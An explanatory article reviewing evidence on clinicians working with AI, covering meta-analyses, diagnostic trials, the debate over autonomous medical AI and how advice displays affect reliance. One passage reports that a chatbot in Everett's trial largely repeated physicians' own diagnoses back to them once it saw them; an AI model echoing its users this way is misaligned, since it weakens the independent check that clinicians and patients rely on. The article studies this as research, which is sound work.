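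A clinician and an AI can do better together than either alone when something about a case indicates which of them is right. In the mammography study from Singapore, when only the AI or only the radiologist suspected cancer, the one that did was usually right. If the hospital had treated an image as suspicious whenever either of them did, this rule would have been right in 223 of the 319 disagreements between the AI and consultants, compared with 174 for the AI and 145 for the consultants. The rule would do much worse in routine screening, where cancers are rare and most additional suspicions are false alarms.

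A list of what each side is good at does not provide such a rule. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* credits AI with consistency and strict application of rules, and people with ethical judgement and an understanding of context. It argues that teams designed around these differences achieve more than their members would separately. Different strengths do produce cases that only the clinician gets right, which complementarity requires, but someone still has to recognise those cases when they come up.

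The arithmetic assumes that the final answer is always either the clinician's or the AI's, which is an important limitation. On open questions, an AI's wrong suggestion might lead a physician to a third answer that is right, and two people or programs drafting a text can each improve the other's work.

### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment included scores for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different measures, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

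| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments. In the comparison with the better of the two, about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform.

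The last two rows explain some of that variation. For example, one set of experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, they were right in 55% of cases, the AI in 73%, and the two together in 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, people were right in 81% of cases, the AI in 73%, and the two together in 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may well be true, but the pattern could arise even if it weren't. Someone reluctant to change her mind might accept 30% of right advice and keep 90% of her own right answers. If the AI alone is right in 20 cases and she alone in 10, as in the first column above, she ends with 75 right answers, five fewer than the AI. If she alone is right in 20 and the AI alone in 10, she ends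 with 81, one more than the 80 she would get without the AI. She judges advice equally well both times. Most people in the experiments on appropriate reliance were reluctant in this way, so reluctance could account for a good part of the difference.

Comparing the combination with the better of clinician or AI alone is also a little unfair to the combination. A meta-analysis can identify the better one after seeing the results, but a hospital has to choose between them before it knows which will do better on its own patients.

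Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, which developers often add, made no significant difference, but the type of task did. When people chose between fixed options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27), whereas when people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination tended to do better (+0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. If it held up in medicine, it would be encouraging for drafting tools, since a doctor can add what the draft lacks and leave the routine sentences to the software.

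In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think dividing the work may give better results, with the AI doing only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three experiments fixed such a division in advance, and their average effect was positive (0.22) but not statistically significant.

At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies, all in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both clinician and AI less often than one might expect. Medical Economics quotes a more negative passage, in which teams did not outperform AI alone,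 or the better of clinician and AI. The two accounts are compatible if the second describes the average, since some teams can beat both members even if the typical team does not.

Working with AI can save time even when it does not improve accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also describes a randomised study by Guido and colleagues, in which staff checked whether cancer patients were suitable for a trial. Staff with AI were as accurate as staff who reviewed the charts by hand, and much faster, which would be useful to a hospital short of staff.

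### Could people learn to combine better?

Participants in these experiments had little chance to find out how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis set up their tasks. In the typical study, people had one session with no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants afterwards which answers had been correct.

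| Experiments | Results | Hedges' g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Across all experiments, there is weak evidence that feedback is associated with better results. The evidence is stronger in experiments where the AI also gave explanations, and there is none in experiments where it did not. Berger and colleagues think explanations help once people can check them against results and learn which ones to believe. If so, this could be partly why explanations alone have done so little in the experiments on clinicians.

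None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways too. The +0.30 figure comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that people learned to follow a better AI only when the task contained useful signals about when the AI was right.

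Clinicians seldom get feedback as good as participants get in an experiment. A radiologist who dismisses an AI warning may not learn for two years that the patient had cancer, and may never learn it if the patient moves away. Even quick feedback is not always enough. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the result of every treatment immediately and still believed the AI's meaningless labels after 60 patients.

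### Cancer images

Radiology has the most evidence that clinicians do better with AI than alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists looked for cancer on X-rays, CT or MRI scans with and without AI, and combined the results of 23. With AI, average sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists found) rose from 66% to 79%, and average specificity (the share of people without cancer whom they correctly cleared) rose from 82% to 87%.

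Zhao and colleagues report that the overall difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against a benefit than it sounds. In most of the studies, the same radiologists read the same images with and without AI, so it would be natural to analyse how much each study's readers changed. Only two studies published the data needed for that, so the reviewers had to calculate one average for readers without AI and another for readers with it, then compare two wide intervals (0.58 to 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.88 for sensitivity). This method loses the main advantage of having each reader serve as their own comparison.

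The quality of the studies is a better reason for doubt. The reviewers had some concern about bias in half of them, mainly because of the order in which radiologists read the images. In four studies, radiologists gave an answer, saw the AI's output and immediately revised their answer, so the reading with AI was always a second look. However, when the reviewers left out seven studies that had no washout period or did not describe one, sensitivity still rose with AI, from 0.61 to 0.74.

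The test sets were also far from normal practice, with cancer in about half of the cases. The median study had five or six readers. One study used 52 oesophageal cancers that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. An AI that finds a few of those will look very useful, but radiologists may rarely see such cases.

Zhao and colleagues set out to measure what AI adds when a radiologist uses it, and excluded studies that only compared AI against radiologists. Their averages therefore cannot show whether radiologists using AI did better than AI alone.

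### Language models and an interval from −32 to 41

There is much less evidence on chatbots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, 2026) searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Two could be combined on an overall score for diagnosis and management. Clinicians with the model scored 4.88 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 9.12 and a 95% prediction interval from −31.65 to 41.42.

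The two intervals answer different questions. The confidence interval is about the average effect across settings like the ones studied. The prediction interval is about the effect in one new setting, such as a hospital that is thinking of buying the tool. It is wider because hospitals differ:

*prediction interval = average effect ± multiplier × √(variance of the true effect between settings + variance of the estimated average)*

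The multiplier is about 2 when there are many studies but usually 12.7 when there are two, because two results give almost no information about how much effects vary from place to place. The published interval extends 36.5 points to either side, which is consistent with a square root of about 2.9 points multiplied by 12.7. If 50 studies had produced the same square root, the interval would have run from roughly −1 to 11.

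The interval includes a 32-point drop in physicians' scores because two studies are too few to rule out much. It does not show that a chatbot has lowered scores by that much. The effect in any particular hospital is still unknown, and the statistically significant average gives little reassurance about it.

The other results are just as uncertain. Across two studies of diagnostic accuracy, clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. Across three studies of time, the average difference was less than half a minute. Documentation quality improved, but by the studies' own measures, between 26% and 36% of the texts contained factual errors or similar inaccuracies, which weakens the hope that people and AI work best together on drafting. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with the model did not always outperform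 it. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### GPT-4 and the physicians who used it

The best-known result of this kind, from late 2023, is in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group they came from.

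The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the physicians working without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

The researchers gave GPT-4 the full case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own prompts, and some had never used the program before. A physician who typed in a brief question never saw the answer that scored 92%, so the trial does not show that physicians saw excellent advice and ignored it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts, or prompts built into the hospital's software, might improve the result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues object more generally that early studies treated language models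 as tools rather than active collaborators.

The scoring may also have favoured the model. A language model can list every finding for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on a typical case and had to write everything down. Some of the 16 points could reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses. The trial was small. For the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8, so a worthwhile benefit is quite possible.

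GPT-4 is now several generations old. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers diagnosed real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital, using only what was in their records at the time. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall. The researchers stressed that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor also sees and hears the patient. One of them doubted that it would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

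This comparison is between physicians and AI, so it doesn't show how well physicians would do with the same model. It does suggest that physicians are moving towards the situation in the right-hand column of the table, where a clinician who uses AI can improve a great deal and still do worse than the AI alone.

### Who gains most

Less accurate clinicians have more mistakes for an AI to correct, so one would expect them to gain more. Zhao and colleagues were able to group readers by experience in 13 of the cancer imaging studies:

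| Experience | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 5 to 9 years | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10 years or more | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The least experienced readers gained 15 points in sensitivity with AI, and the most experienced gained 8. With AI, the least experienced readers found the same share of cancers as the most experienced did without it. These figures are rough because the groups come from partly different studies and often contain only one reader per study. But in one of the larger studies, in which 18 readers looked for lung cancer on X-rays, AI also raised the sensitivity of readers with under five years' experience to a level similar to that of readers with ten or more.

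Clinicians with years of practice can still lack expertise in a particular task. In another of the studies, two general radiologists judged how far tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread, work that head and neck specialists normally do. Their specificity rose from 0.48 to 0.96 with AI.

Inexperienced clinicians gain the most from a good AI system, but a bad one would probably also harm them the most. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists did much worse than very experienced ones after a wrong suggestion from the AI. A hospital that gives junior clinicians an AI to make up for a shortage of senior ones is therefore relying heavily on the AI's accuracy.

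Experts are less likely to be misled by wrong advice partly because they accept less advice of any kind, as Küper's more experienced dermatologists did. This protects patients as long as the expert is usually right when the two disagree. Once the AI is clearly better than the expert, the same habit leads the expert to reject correct advice, and the pair scores lower than the AI alone.

It is not yet clear whether clinical experience or experience with chatbots affects how much physicians benefit from using them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 raised residents' scores by an estimated 3 points and those of fully qualified physicians by 0.5. Physicians who used such programs more than once a month gained 5 points, and the others lost half a point. The subgroups were so small that all of these differences could easily be due to chance.

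### Would patients be better off without the physician?

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Its opening, reprinted in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, states that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The argument then goes as follows:

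1. AI alone is, or soon will be, consistently better than physicians alone at these tasks.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together.
3. So a physician who supervises the AI in order to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

The four authors expect AI to be ready to work without a physician in some workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

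In some studies, AI systems did much better than physicians. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that Google's system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of cases. In a third study, a Microsoft system was correct roughly four times as often as physicians, although Medical Economics notes that these physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

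Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated patients and written cases, as the authors admit. They discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, and newer models have probably widened the gap, but the authors' evidence for the second premise is just as old. Vaccaro's experiments end in June 2023, and the figures of 92% and 76% for GPT-4 come from the trial by Goh and colleagues.

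The age of the evidence matters less for the second premise, since people may treat advice from a better AI much as they treated advice from older systems, and the condition for complementarity gets harder to meet as AI improves. The bigger problem is that the premise treats an average as a rule. Vaccaro's −0.54 is an average over very different experiments. Liu found that teams did not outperform AI alone, but this does not mean they did worse. Supervision that fails on average can still work for some people, such as the triage nurses who seldom disagreed with their program and generally outperformed it.

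The authors make an exception for radiology, where they think physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They attribute the harm from supervision outside radiology mainly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This explanation fits, since a team can do worse than the AI alone only when the physician rejects its advice. Training or a better design might reduce such errors, which would make it unnecessary to remove the physician.

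Two of the article's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association, the article's main opponent, represents the physicians whose work is at stake.

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI cannot replace physician judgement. In an interview for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), Whyte questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The AMA's framework for the physician's role, published that week, names human connection,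 clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as lasting duties.

According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the article was a forecast for the next four years.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI is ready to work alone. They do not show that a physician's supervision improves its decisions, and the experiments on automation bias offer little support for that claim. The association's case is more persuasive on matters that accuracy scores do not measure, such as who explains a bad prognosis and who is accountable for a mistake. A physician could take on both roles without making the final decision on every diagnosis.

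Robert Wachter, a physician whose book *A Giant Leap* prompted Emanuel to take up the subject, holds a position between the two. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But Wachter thinks the *JAMA* article neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and compares them to doormen, who were supposed to be replaced by automatic doors but turned out to do much more than open doors.

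Much of their exchange was about whether AI can gather the facts itself. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case to it than when it received a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied, in a response that Wachter published in September, that the lay people were describing someone else's symptoms. One of them turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be unlikely to do. The criticism is reasonable, but real patients also leave out details they don't know are important.

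Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The complaint about simulations doesn't apply here because the visits were real, and the study includes physicians who could use the AI, which the study in *Science* did not set out to test. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. If many of them didn't, the study shows that AI did better than physicians, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when physicians weigh its advice.

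Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue that doormen, unlike physicians, do not cause deaths. They cite an estimate that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That is a good reason to give physicians help, but not a reason to prefer AI alone to physicians with AI, since either might prevent many of those errors.

The debate has since moved into politics. In late September 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that physicians objected, in the same week that the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States. McKinsey's figure does not measure whether patients fare better when a physician checks the AI's work. For most of that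 work, nobody has yet compared physicians alone, AI alone and the two together on real patients.

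## When and how AI advice is presented

A hospital can often choose what its AI software shows clinicians and when, even though it usually can't make the software more accurate. The software might show its advice only after a radiologist has recorded her own judgment, describe a risk instead of recommending an action, add a confidence rating, or show nothing when its answer is likely to be wrong. Each choice can change how much clinicians rely on the advice. Ideally, they would rely more on correct advice and less on incorrect advice, but some of these features make them rely more on both or less on both.

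### Before or after the clinician's own answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see or give, which psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer along with the image may anchor on it. If she has to record her own answer first, she studies the image without that influence, but she may then anchor on her own answer and dismiss advice that would have corrected it.

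Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to work as a partner in diagnosis and used the written cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the chatbot and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted in the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The chatbot could also list where its opinion and the physician's agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

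The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which is not statistically significant. But the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect patient care. This was a secondary comparison, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison the trial was designed to test.

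The 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, so that group's gain of about 7 points includes any benefit of reviewing a case a second time.

Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one, by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, as summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one followed the other. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested both orders with veterinary radiologists. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) did the same with doctors who diagnosed rare hormonal diseases, in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with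 Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*.

| | Participants | Advice before committing to an answer | Advice after committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 52 studies in health care | Better | Worse |
| Cabitza | Clinicians making diagnoses | Better | Worse |
| Everett | 70 physicians | Average score 85% | Average score 82% |
| Fogliato | 19 veterinary radiologists | 91% of findings right | 90% of findings right |
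| Huang | 11 physicians | 45% to 62% of cases right, depending on the physician | 48% to 56% of cases right |

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the labels. Clinicians could see the advice before they committed to an answer in Liu's "simultaneous" mode, Cabitza's advice-before-assessment condition and Everett's AI-first group. All three results point in favour of this, although Everett's overall difference could be due to chance. No study in the table found that clinicians were clearly more accurate when they had to commit first.

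The case for committing first is that it should protect clinicians when the AI is wrong, which average accuracy can hide. Fogliato's experiment is the one in the table that allows a direct check. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven of them saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after giving provisional answers. The overall accuracy figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time. It is more useful to look separately at right and wrong advice, for the findings on which radiologists disagree least:

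| | Accuracy with advice alongside the image | Accuracy with advice after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the advice with the image seems to have helped slightly, by 2 points, when the advice was right and harmed slightly more, by 4 points, when it was wrong. As with explanations, the overall effect then depends on how often the AI is right. With these figures, showing the advice with the image is better if the AI is right in more than two-thirds of cases. That threshold is imprecise, because the standard errors of the underlying percentages are between 1 and 4 points. But differences in AI accuracy could explain why most of the results disagree. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored well above the physicians without it, so an order that led them to rely on it more would raise their scores. The same order could lower scores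 at a hospital whose AI is less accurate than its staff.

How sure clinicians are of their first answer probably matters too. When Fogliato's radiologists disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their provisional answers. Küper's dermatologists, who also answered first, were similarly reluctant to change theirs. But the five specialists in Huang's study who answered first later corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. Their cases were extremely difficult, and junior specialists without AI got only about 35% of them right. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Answering first may therefore do little to stop clinicians from taking good advice when they know they are guessing.

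Huang and colleagues found the opposite of the usual anchoring pattern. The results of physicians who saw the AI's advice second correlated more strongly with the AI's results (0.72 to 0.88) than those of physicians who had the advice from the start (0.29 to 0.75). Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians with early access treated the AI as one more source of information and kept their own judgement. This is possible, but the two groups were different people, and only the early-access group included residents. With five physicians in one group and six in the other, individual habits could account for the difference.

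A second opinion is most useful if it is independent, but Everett's trial showed that the chatbot's output could be influenced by the physicians' own answers. Physicians in the AI-second group gave the chatbot their answers along with the case, and the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering those answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, their 2025 preprint, explains that they checked this by comparing a sample of physicians' first answers with the chatbot's output in both groups. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's list in 48% of cases when it had received them and in only 3% when it had not.

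The chatbot therefore seems to have repeated what physicians told it, which would make its second opinion less likely to correct them. Some of the AI-first group's small advantage may come from this rather than from the physicians' thinking. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer. Software that reads only the image doesn't have this problem.

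Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also take longer. Cases took 688 seconds on average in Everett's AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, but the difference was not statistically significant until the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. Fogliato's radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in both orders, but those who answered first found the AI less useful. A busy clinician might also enter a token first answer just to see the advice, in which case the extra step would have no benefit.

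In return, the hospital gets a record of clinicians' first answers, which it needs to measure appropriate reliance.

Other ways to make people think before they see advice include having them request the AI's answer or wait while it loads. In research cited by Fogliato and colleagues, these methods improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but decisions took longer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that making the AI optional did not fully protect physicians from automation bias.

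### A chatbot that compares both opinions

Goh and colleagues found that access to ordinary GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only about 2 points, whereas Everett's two groups gained about 7 and 10 points. Both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the AI alone did about equally well in each. Everett and colleagues conclude that the gains came from tailoring the chatbot for collaboration rather than from a better model.

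Everett's trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, so this conclusion rests on a comparison with the physicians in Goh's earlier trial. Only 8% of Everett's physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that Everett's physicians had to paste in the whole case, while Goh's wrote their own prompts and may have left out important facts. If that accounts for most of the improvement, a hospital could get it by connecting the chatbot to the patient's record, without any comparison of opinions.

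The discussion with the chatbot was apparently not essential, since 14 of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group never wrote anything beyond the required input and all 14 still changed some of their answers. The comparison was optional in the AI-first group, and the chatbot failed to display it in about 10% of AI-second cases. To find out whether the comparison helps, researchers would have to give all physicians the same advice but show only half of them the comparison.

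The physicians liked the tool, and about 96% said its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. This confidence was not always justified. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the advice but fell in 12.

### Instructions and descriptions

The same prediction can appear as an instruction ("call the police") or as a description ("this call was flagged for risk of violence"). An instruction spares the clinician from working out what the prediction means for her decision, but that might also be the step where she notices that the advice makes no sense.

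*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the difference with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

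One group of participants received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as a recommendation or as a flag for risk of violence. When the model would have recommended medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

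The odds ratios in the table show how many times higher the odds of clinicians calling the police were when the model suggested it. A ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |

If clinicians would call the police in 40% of cases without such a suggestion, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise this to about 65%, and an odds ratio of 0.87 would lower it to about 37%. Clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations as readily as the unbiased model's, so they evidently did not notice the bias or did not act on it.

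The biased model's recommendations made clinicians' decisions biased. Clinicians without AI were no more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for others. When clinicians saw the model's recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for men identified as Muslim as for the rest. When they saw the model's flags instead, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1.

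The last comparison is less clear than it looks, because the published intervals imply that the two wordings differed significantly for Muslim men but not for African-American men. The evidence that clinicians followed the biased model's recommendations more than its flags is much stronger.

Clinicians also seem to have followed the unbiased model less when it used flags (1.57 compared with 2.74, a difference just short of significance). If flags only weakened all advice, they would protect people from a bad model but lose part of the benefit of a good one. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags and not to the biased model's, which suggests some ability to tell them apart. One possible reason, according to Adam and colleagues, is that the biased model suggested the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. They might not have become suspicious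 of a model that made errors less often.

The experiment measured only whether decisions depended on race or religion, not whether they were correct. The recommendation and the flag also differed in content as well as tone, since the recommendation named an action and the flag named a risk. A description can still strongly influence a decision. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians considered diuretics far more often after the display merely mentioned them.

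The only other study of communication style in Jackson's review found that a more assertive style improved clinicians' attitudes to the AI in some respects. A hospital that chose the wording its staff liked best could therefore be choosing the wording that makes the AI's errors more persuasive.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence signal could be more useful than a change of order or wording, because it can lead clinicians to give more weight to some advice and less to the rest. In the earlier example of 100 patients, both the clinician and the AI were right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20 and only the clinician in 10. Suppose a light is green in 18 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right, and red in 8 of the 10 where only the clinician was right. A clinician who accepts green advice and rejects red advice would get 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 right, more than she or the AI would alone.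 If the light were green equally often for right and wrong advice, it would not help her decide which advice to accept.

Clinicians may find an AI's errors harder to resist when it seems confident. Two studies in Jackson's review examined how clinicians respond to a stated level of certainty. In a study of electrocardiograms by Knoery and colleagues (2019), clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw how certain the algorithm was, but their performance fell when it indicated high certainty. Jackson and colleagues see this as a possible sign of automation bias. In a study of chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues (2024), experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not, so a warning of low confidence may be most useful to people who can work out the answer themselves.

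How an AI's confidence is displayed can affect clinicians' decisions more than the confidence level itself. In Fogliato's study, radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red triangle if it was 60% or more. Among those who saw the output with the image, 48% reported a finding when the AI's confidence was between 60% and 65%, but only 20% did when it was between 55% and 59%. After the researchers accounted for the gradual effect of the percentage, the triangle was associated with a rise of about 24 percentage points in reporting. The rise was 11 points among radiologists who had given their own answer before seeing the output. Colours and symbols therefore make a small difference in confidence look large, and whoever sets the threshold has considerable influence over the diagnosis.

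Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light for each case. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

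Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups saw the same errors, so the trial is good evidence that the signals as a whole improved performance on these cases. It also suggests that such signals can help physicians who have already had training.

The published abstract gives only this combined result, not separate effects for right and wrong advice, and different effects could produce the same average. If the signals made no difference in the three cases with right advice, they raised scores by about 15 points in the three with wrong advice. If they made physicians so suspicious that scores fell by 5 points after right advice, they must have raised scores by about 20 points after wrong advice. A hospital whose AI is usually right would benefit much less in the second situation, and could even do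 worse. If 90% of the advice were right, for example, scores would fall by an average of 2.5 points.

The two parts of the design match the two remedies Guo and colleagues suggested, telling people how accurate the AI is overall and giving them better information about each case. Because every physician in the treatment group received both, the trial can't show which part helped. Another study in Jackson's review found that clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures, so telling people its overall accuracy does not necessarily make them more careful.

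Rating by other language models is practical because nobody needs to know the correct diagnosis. However, the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and these may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. If three models agree with a wrong diagnosis, the physician will see a green light.

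### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

If a hospital can predict which AI advice is probably wrong, it could hide that advice so that clinicians don't have to resist it. A second program, sometimes called an auditor, estimates whether each of the AI's predictions is reliable, and clinicians see only the predictions that pass this check.

Wang, Ding and colleagues proposed this in a 2023 study of AI suppression. Jackson and colleagues list that study as one of two in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts did. If that is typical, hiding bad advice should protect non-experts most. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, consider the 2023 results promising but note that the study did not assess how suppression affected the combined performance of clinicians and AI.

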